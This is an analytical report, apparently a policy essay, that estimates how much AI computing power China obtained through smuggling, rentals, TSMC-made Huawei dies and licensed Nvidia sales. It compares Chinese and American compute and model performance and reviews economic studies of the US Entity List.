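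Individual reports like these establish a minimum, but the total is much harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025 and subtracts the chips that companies keep for their own use, which leaves about 9 million available to rent. Those serve customers worldwide, so Chinese companies must rent far fewer. A 1 percent share would be 90,000 H100-equivalents, and a 7 percent share would be 630,000, close to Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. The public evidence isn't good enough to choose between these figures.

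Rented chips are also hard to compare with owned ones. A company that rents 12,000 chips for a month gets the same computing time as one that owns 1,000 for a year, but the renter can train a large model much sooner. Rentals are easier for American officials to stop, because BIS can pressure an operator in Malaysia to drop a customer but can do little about a server in Shenzhen.

Operators' licence applications under the November 2026 rule are likely to give BIS the first systematic record of this trade. These applications are normally confidential, so the public may not see the figures.

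### Chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei's use of other design firms to order from TSMC may have brought China as much computing power as all the smuggling of Nvidia chips. CNAS, relying on examinations of dismantled Ascend chips and on reports from Reuters and CSIS, says TSMC made between 2 and 3 million dies for Huawei. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two of them, and CNAS assumed that 75 percent of the attempts to package them succeed:

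2 million ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 chips

3 million ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 1,125,000 chips

Commonly quoted speeds put the 910C at about 80 percent of an H100. On that assumption the dies are worth 600,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents.

This estimate covers what Huawei could make from the dies, not what it had running by a particular date. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024, so Huawei's output may have depended on its stockpile. Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and domestic production together by the end of 2025. If that total includes Huawei's chips, 600,000 to 900,000 from TSMC's dies would be at least half of it, leaving a limited share for Nvidia's lawful sales and Chinese factories' output. Some of the dies may therefore not have become working chips by then.

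TSMC told American officials about a possible violation in October 2024. By April 2025, sources had told Reuters that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more. According to CNAS, BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that did not knowingly break the rules. TSMC's culpability depends partly on how suspicious the orders should have looked, but the chips reached a company on the Entity List without the licence that the foreign direct product rule required.

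This case would be harder to repeat than smuggling. A smuggler can set up another shell company within weeks, but an order for millions of advanced dies has to go through one of very few factories. Since January 2025, those factories have had to presume that such chips are controlled. Another order on the same scale would be hard to hide, though smaller orders through unlisted designers remain possible.

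### Licensed and other lawful sales

Nvidia's largest legal sales to China after the October 2023 rules were of the H20, which needed no licence until April 2025. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch converts to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The actual number of H20s was much larger, with about a million shipped in 2024 alone, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cites. In the summer of 2025 the United States agreed to let sales resume, but China then restricted H20 imports and sales did not recover.

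#### The H200 policy

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. The announcement followed his meeting with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS carried out the decision in January 2026 by moving to case-by-case review for the H200.

The conditions include export compliance procedures at the Chinese buyer, which must screen its own customers, and independent testing of the chip's performance and security in the United States, according to a BIS press release quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they have to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25 percent tariff when they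 enter.

An American laboratory can check the chips before export, but afterwards BIS depends heavily on the buyer. A Chinese cloud company has to screen its customers for the US government, whose inspectors have trouble visiting the company. BIS can refuse further licences if it learns of misuse, which is a threat to a company that wants more chips, but BIS may have no reliable way to find out.

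#### From 3.4 million requests to a few deliveries

Licensing figures are normally secret. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26 percent, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Some of the remaining applications may still have been under review rather than refused.

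The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered chips from Nvidia and AMD. They included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to supply Chinese buyers. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would amount to 879,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median estimate for two years of smuggling. Any weaker chips among them would lower that figure.

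In July 2026 Under Secretary Kessler told the same committee that shipments of the H200 and equivalent chips were a "very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial", as quoted in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August. China allowed only part of each company's purchase into the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The rest had to stay in places such as Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but the committee's records show 150,000 for Tencent.

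Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, the quarter's sales come to 60,000 to 80,000 chips, or 7 to 9 percent of the number BIS had approved. This is consistent with a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

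Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number doesn't fit well with Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times those sales. Kessler's description of shipments as trivial covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so nearly all the chips would have had to arrive after mid-July. Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold, or the sources may have been wrong about the number. Either way, Chinese import policy was limiting H200 deliveries more than American licensing was.

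### The routes on one scale

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range | Period | Did it break US rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Through 2025 | Yes |
| TSMC dies for Huawei | 750,000 | 600,000 to 900,000 | Up to late 2024 | Yes |
| H20 sales | 220,000 | Single estimate | 2024 to April 2025 | No |
| Licensed H200 sales | 70,000 | 60,000 to 80,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | No |
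| Remote access | No reliable central estimate | Far below 9 million | 2022 to 2025 | Mostly not |

More of the chips that have entered China since the start of 2024 probably came through export control violations than through permitted sales. Permitted sales of the H20 and H200 total about 290,000 H100-equivalents, which equals the bottom of Epoch's range for smuggling. Huawei's dies add to the total from violations, even if a good share of them never became working chips. The conclusion is less secure if the two largest smuggling cases are unique, because my rough figure of 225,000 for that scenario is below the permitted total.

 

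The table leaves out the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold lawfully before November 2023, so permitted sales would look larger over the whole period since 2022.

Counting rentals could reverse the result. Smuggling and the TSMC dies together exceed permitted sales by about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. To close that gap, Chinese companies would have to be renting about 12 percent of the world's rentable capacity, or about 4 percent if Huawei's dies are left out. The balance could also change if the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist and China lets them in. Permitted sales would then roughly triple to 890,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median estimate for smuggling.

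## Comparisons of Chinese and American computing power and models

The controls can serve their purpose even if many chips reach Chinese users, as long as Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones and the shortage holds back their AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are more about advanced AI systems than about semiconductors. The American lead in computing power is large and growing. The American lead in models almost disappeared on some tests in early 2026, then grew again.

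### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest current estimate of China's share, just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch estimated how many AI chips the leading designers had sold and divided them among buyers using company accounts, spending figures and analysts' estimates. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue (Epoch AI, 2026). The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

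Chinese companies' computing power grew almost fivefold in two years, from 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to about 1.16 million, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Their share of the world total fell because American companies were buying faster. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch worked out from the electrical capacity of its data centers.

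Customs records give a higher share. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, so researchers can follow them from there to the countries that import them, then add the chips China makes itself. By this method, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI. The American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, while China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, as reported by 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere:

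(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) = about 0.5

ChinaTalk also counted chips that Chinese companies use abroad. It estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rentals were the largest and least certain part, at about 1 million. A companion article estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models would need for training and serving users, and reached nearly the same number. The two authors compared results only after finishing, but some of the agreement could be luck because the ranges are so wide.

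| Estimate | Chinese share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | Just over 5 percent | Lawfully bought chips, including Huawei's |
| Epoch AI, customs and production | About 10 percent | Chips that ended up in China |
| ChinaTalk, all routes | About 14 percent | Smuggled and rented chips as well |

These figures are compatible. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the 1.16 million gives 1.82 million, or about 9 percent of a world total of 20 million.

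An official Chinese figure is similar. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an H100 performs 0.989 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so the total would equal about 1.6 million H100s, or half that if officials were counting 8-bit operations. Beijing's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops, or 9.8 million petaflops (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If the target refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 9.9 million H100s, less than half of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone.

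All these totals could be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of known Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers have verified. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At roughly 0.7 to 1.3 kilowatts each, that would be 1.2 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. The controls would then look much leakier, but China's total would still not be close to the American one.

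### How much Huawei can make

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips, so its output is the best indication of how far China can replace imports. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker:

Huawei: 1.5 million × 0.59 = about 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia: 5.9 million × 3.9 = about 23 million H100-equivalents

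880,000 ÷ 23 million = about 4 percent

Huawei reaches only 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Epoch estimated Huawei's output from the company's memory supply, because each chip needs memory and Huawei is short of fast memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, more plentiful memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
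| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the December 2024 restriction, and Epoch expects this supply to run out in 2026. If Huawei then depended on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This is closer to a low scenario than a forecast, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which account for half of this year's production, and smuggling. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as its domestic suppliers provided, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

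Restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit Huawei in a different way. SMIC, which makes its chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Huawei could use larger pieces of silicon, but they are more likely to contain a defect. Suppose 70 percent of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, the share of working 800-square-millimetre chips would be:

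0.70^(800 ÷ 137) = about 12 percent

Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two dies of about 400 square millimetres, down from 665 in the previous model, probably for this reason.

Huawei's 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap is smaller in memory speed. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch assumed, the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in a product due at the end of 2026, though communication between distant chips slows the system. Huawei presented a faster timetable for its future chips in September 2026, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

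### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates power use from the cooling equipment, which is visible from above. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power a building can use. Four densely cooled buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Satellite images showed signs of activity at three of them, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" where fan blades had moved between exposures. After allowing for empty racks, the report estimates that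 170 megawatts were in use.

Satellites can't identify chips inside a building. Cottier and Bye inferred the models from what Huawei had been selling four months before each building opened, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs:

105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.34 = about 82,500 H100-equivalents

Rounding explains the small difference from 81,000. The 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2, so the site is much smaller even at the top of that range. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and the search could have missed a larger one.

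The comparison partly reflects how China distributes its chips. Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the 910Cs sold, so Huawei or its customers could have built a much larger site by putting more of the chips in one place. But the American sites are growing faster. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while Horinger should reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record kept growing at that pace, Horinger would then have about 3 percent of the largest site's capacity.

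### How far Chinese models trail

Researchers often express the gap between Chinese and American models in months, counted from when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. This requires a scale that can compare models released years apart, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one score. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November 2026.

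Other measures compare scores on the same day:

| Date | Gap between the best models | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 17.5 to 31.6 points | Stanford AI Index |
| January 2026 | 4 points | Artificial Analysis index |
| March 2026 | 2.7 points | Stanford AI Index, with user votes |
| June 2026 | 6 percent, down from 9 percent in May | Bloomberg Intelligence |
| October 2026 | About 3 percent | China Daily |
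| 8 December 2026 | 18 points | Artificial Analysis index, revised |

The Stanford figures come from a dashboard, *US vs China*. Bloomberg Intelligence had found an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, called the October figure the lowest on record. Two months later, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

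The measures differ too much to form a single trend line. Stanford's early figures and its 2026 figure appear to come from different tests, so the change of test may explain part of the narrowing. Easy tests also make differences look smaller. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another 94, the gap is 3 points, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. Artificial Analysis made its index harder during 2026. It raised the weight of unpublished questions to 60 percent and the weight of complex tasks in which the model works as an agent to 55 percent. This revision may account for some of the increase in the gap from 4 points in January to about 12 in the autumn.

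New American models account for most of the rise in the gap from 12 points to 18. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. The lag measured in months can grow by at most one month per month as long as the Chinese score doesn't fall. The six-point jump therefore added only about a month to the lag, and one good Chinese release could reverse it.

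The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed from 2023 to early 2026 while the chip controls were in force, which is the best evidence for critics of the controls. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year and argued that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. The prediction about computing power has held up better than the one about models.

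### What Chinese developers say and which chips they use

Even when the gap in scores was small, Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations, as eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January. In April, DeepSeek said it expected to cut the price of its V4-Pro model later in the year as Huawei made more Ascend 950 chips (Fortune, 2026), which suggests that a chip shortage was keeping the price up. By September, Huawei had shelved a plan to sell its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

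A Huawei executive also made the opposite case in 2025, saying that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells an alternative to Nvidia, so it has good reason to say so. Its decision to hold back exports a year later is more informative because the company gave up sales by doing so.

Chinese chips are handling more of the computing needed to answer AI users' queries. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had adapted an earlier version to more than eight chip designs, including ones from Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model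 for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of the number Epoch expects Huawei to make this year.

Training on Chinese chips has been harder. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei says its processors played a role in training V4, but according to Quartz (2026), outsiders do not know how large it was. A Huawei-led team later said it had used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for post-training (further training after a model's main run) on DeepSeek's largest models (Tom's Hardware).

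Other companies report complete training runs on Chinese chips. Baidu trained a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If each accelerator were as fast as a 910C, the cluster would have the computing power of about 38,000 H100s. Epoch AI still expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

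### Training one model and serving many users

A country with a small share of the world's computing power can still train a strong model. CSIS estimates that training GPT-4 required about 25,000 processors, and Horinger alone has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is about eight times that. Frontier training now takes far more computing power than GPT-4 did, but one well-supplied company could come close to the frontier while the rest of the country is short of chips.

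Serving users is different because the work grows with every user and every task. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. Suppose each generates 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) a day, and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At about two operations per parameter:

345 million × 5,000 × 200 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 4 × 10^18 operations per second

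An H100 running at a tenth of its peak 8-bit speed performs about 2 × 10^14 operations per second, so this would take about 20,000 H100s. If the same people used AI agents that generate a hundred times as many tokens, it would take 2 million, more than all the chips in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. The inputs are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a shortage that hardly affects one training run could severely limit agents.

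AI companies also use computing power for research. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. If AI systems do more AI research, companies with more chips can run more of these systems, and a gap in computing power could later become a gap in models. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to 1.8 million B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

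### What the two gaps can prove

A small gap between models does not establish that the controls failed, and a large gap in computing power does not establish that they worked. Each has several possible explanations:

| Finding | Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model gap | Controls failed | Chinese developers have nearly as much computing power as American ones |
| Small model gap | Efficient engineering | Chinese models need less computing and cost less per task |
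| Small model gap | Distillation | Chinese models do worse on unpublished tests, and fall back when American companies block copying |
| Small model gap | Stockpiles | The gap widens as foreign chips and memory run out |
| Large computing gap | Controls worked | Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get |
| Large computing gap | Lower investment | Available chips go unsold |
| Large computing gap | Beijing's limits | Chips with American licences wait outside the mainland |

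#### Why Chinese models came so close

The estimates of national computing power suggest that the controls have not failed overall. Even ChinaTalk's total, which allows generously for rentals, puts China far behind the United States. But the controls could still have failed to keep frontier chips from a few leading Chinese developers, because enough chips leaked for several large training runs.

In mid-2026, efficient engineering was a well-supported explanation for the small gap between Chinese and American models. Bloomberg Intelligence described Chinese companies as taking a leaner approach than American ones, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shift to compute-efficient models with China's move to domestic chips. If a shortage of chips forced Chinese companies to become more efficient, export controls helped narrow the gap that critics cite as evidence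 against the controls.

Chinese models' cost advantage has since weakened. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. A low price per token saves little if a model needs many more tokens to finish a task. This comparison covers only two models, and DeepSeek's prices may compare better.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which saves much of the computing needed to develop those abilities independently. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. An American official told Reuters in November that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models narrowed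 the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The events of late 2026 fit the distillation explanation fairly well. The gap was larger on an index with more unpublished questions, and it widened as American companies were cracking down on copying. But models trained on the public tests would also do worse on unpublished questions, and the crackdown coincided with a series of strong American releases. If distillation was important, the performance of Chinese models is weak evidence of what China could achieve with its own chips, and stopping distillation would require protecting American models as well as controlling hardware.

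The effect of stockpiles is harder to judge because the stockpiled memory is only now running out. Models take months to train, and the chips already installed will keep working, so any effect on Chinese models' scores should appear in 2027 or later.

#### Why China has so little computing power

American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, against China's $12.4 billion, according to *US vs China*. These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out most of what large companies spend from their own revenue. Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba alone expect to spend $111 billion on data centers and other AI investments in 2026, according to an estimate quoted by Chip Briefing. Weak demand could still limit Chinese spending, as China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

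Supply seems to be the tighter limit, since Huawei can't satisfy its domestic customers, smugglers find buyers for restricted servers, and companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. Buildings and electricity seem less scarce than chips. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States. China therefore has more than 40 percent of the American capacity, but it has only about a seventh of the American AI computing power. The comparison is rough because much of this capacity serves ordinary computing. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's electricity supply could help it narrow the gap, but companies would still need chips to use that electricity.

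Beijing's own limits became important in 2026, when Chinese customs officials initially blocked the newly licensed H200s. The historian Chris Miller, in an article reposted on SemiWiki, says Beijing has an incentive to appear to be blocking chips, both to make Chinese companies buy domestic ones and to persuade Washington that China doesn't need American ones. If so, the refusal may be partly a bargaining position.

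These limits can't explain why China had so few top Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, because American rules barred those chips at the time. But the limits do mean that some of the shortage in 2026 is China's choice. The amounts are large enough to matter. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

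#### Observations that would separate the explanations

If the gap between American and Chinese models widened in 2027, the cause would be hard to identify. Chinese developers will be running short of foreign memory, American companies will be restricting distillation, and operators abroad will need licences to keep renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

If Beijing admits the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, several companies will gain computing power quickly while their engineers and access to American models stay much the same. That would make it easier to isolate the effect of the chip shortage. A clear improvement on unpublished tests within a year would suggest that a lack of chips had been holding the companies back. If they mainly used the chips to serve more customers and their scores barely moved, the shortage would have mattered more for deployment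 than for training.

Comparing Chinese companies with one another could also help explain the small gap between Chinese and American models. If distillation explains it, blocking distillation should hurt the companies that relied on it most, however many chips they have. If computing power explains more, companies with large numbers of Nvidia chips should pull ahead of those that depend on Ascend chips. This comparison would require companies to disclose which chips they used for each model, which DeepSeek has not done even for V4.

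## Statistical studies of listed firms and their suppliers

Economists can study the Entity List by comparing the Chinese companies that BIS restricts with competitors it leaves alone. A similar comparison among Chinese AI companies would require chip inventories that the companies don't publish. Studies of the Entity List cover sales, jobs, patents and trade rather than AI models. They bear on a common objection to the controls, that they cost American companies the revenue that pays for research while speeding up China's drive to make its own chips.

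Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose an American supplier had annual sales of $100 million before BIS listed one of its Chinese customers and $104 million afterwards. Over the same years, similar suppliers without a listed customer grew from $100 million to $113 million:

Affected supplier: 104 − 100 = +4

Similar suppliers: 113 − 100 = +13

Estimated effect: 4 − 13 = −$9 million

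The supplier lost $9 million even though its sales rose. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affected both equally, such as a boom in chip demand. The result is right only if the two groups would have grown by the same amount without the listing. Nobody can observe that, so economists match firms by features such as industry and size, and check that the groups followed similar trends in earlier years.

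### What American suppliers lose

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper revised in 2025, covers 655 companies that exported to China between 2007 and 2022. Of these, 126 had a customer that BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. Compared with exporters of similar size in the same industry, these suppliers lost 8.6 percent of their revenue, with a 95 percent range of roughly 3 to 14 percent. They cut employment by 6.6 percent (roughly 1 to 12 percent) but did not significantly change their capital spending. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 percent in the 20 days after a listing, after allowing for movements in the wider market. This was a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them.

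The revenue estimate leaves out 17 cases in which a later listing of the same customer lowered the supplier's share price more than the first listing did. This skews the sample towards listings that did real damage, although the economists report similar but less precise results when they include all the cases.

Affected suppliers also ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often, perhaps because they feared that these customers would pass goods on to listed ones. They formed fewer new relationships in China too. The paper puts that decline at 60 to 68 percent, and Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a post on the bank's blog, repeats the figure. But the underlying coefficients are −0.472 and −0.523, which imply a smaller fall:

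e^(−0.472) − 1 = −38 percent

e^(−0.523) − 1 = −41 percent

Even at 40 percent, the caution is substantial. A listing therefore restricts more companies than it names, which partly makes up for the list's poor coverage of affiliates.

The side effects may extend beyond China. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found that American firms affected by the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries.

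#### From lost revenue to lost research

Lower revenue doesn't necessarily mean less research, and Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending. Two other studies looked at innovation and reached different conclusions. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* compares affected and unaffected firms and reports that innovation declined among American suppliers of listed companies. Both could be right, since a leading chip company can replace lost Chinese sales more easily than a small supplier can.

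*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) simulates a complete break with China, which would go much further than the actual controls, and estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion, so most of the lost business would go to companies in friendly economies.

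CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* replies to Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed paper. It accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the remedy is to get allies to adopt the same controls. That would protect American market share but would not restore the lost sales.

### What listing does to a Chinese company

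Chinese companies on the Entity List seem to lose much more than their American suppliers do. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared 149 listed companies with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, total assets 36 percent lower and employment 33 percent lower, all statistically significant effects. The companies' solvency did not change significantly, so the economists conclude that listing makes companies smaller without driving them out of business.

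A company with the average changes in revenue and employment would have about 37 percent less revenue per employee (0.42 ÷ 0.67 = 0.63). This crude measure of productivity suggests that listed companies keep workers they can't fully use.

A drop in revenue this large is surprising, because the Entity List restricts a company's purchases, not its sales. Without American parts, a company may make worse products or fail to fill its orders. Customers may also avoid a supplier that the United States has blacklisted.

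The 58 percent figure could be too high or too low. The economists included only companies with at least three years of financial data after listing, so they missed any that closed quickly. They also could not see whether listed companies set up new affiliates. If a group moved half its business to an unlisted affiliate, the listed company's revenue would fall by 50 percent while the group as a whole lost nothing. The 149 companies are also only 12 percent of the 1,227 Chinese names the study started with. Most of the others were left out because they had too little financial data.

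### Research spending and patents

Studies of whether restricted companies do more research have conflicting results. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), found that listed companies filed fewer patents. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a large increase in research after an earlier American rule. Two studies of the Entity List, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found increases, but a third, *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), found none. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang) found harm at first and a benefit later.

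| Study | Chinese companies studied | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Companies listed from 2013 to 2019, matched by sector and earlier patents | Patents down 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality |
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods restricted in 2007; data for 2000 to 2013 | Research spending up 49 percent, patents up 41 percent |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers | Research intensity up 16.58 percent the next year |
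| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Publicly traded companies, 2017 to 2022 | Patents and research spending up |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Matched companies, 2015 to 2022 | No increase in research spending or intensity |
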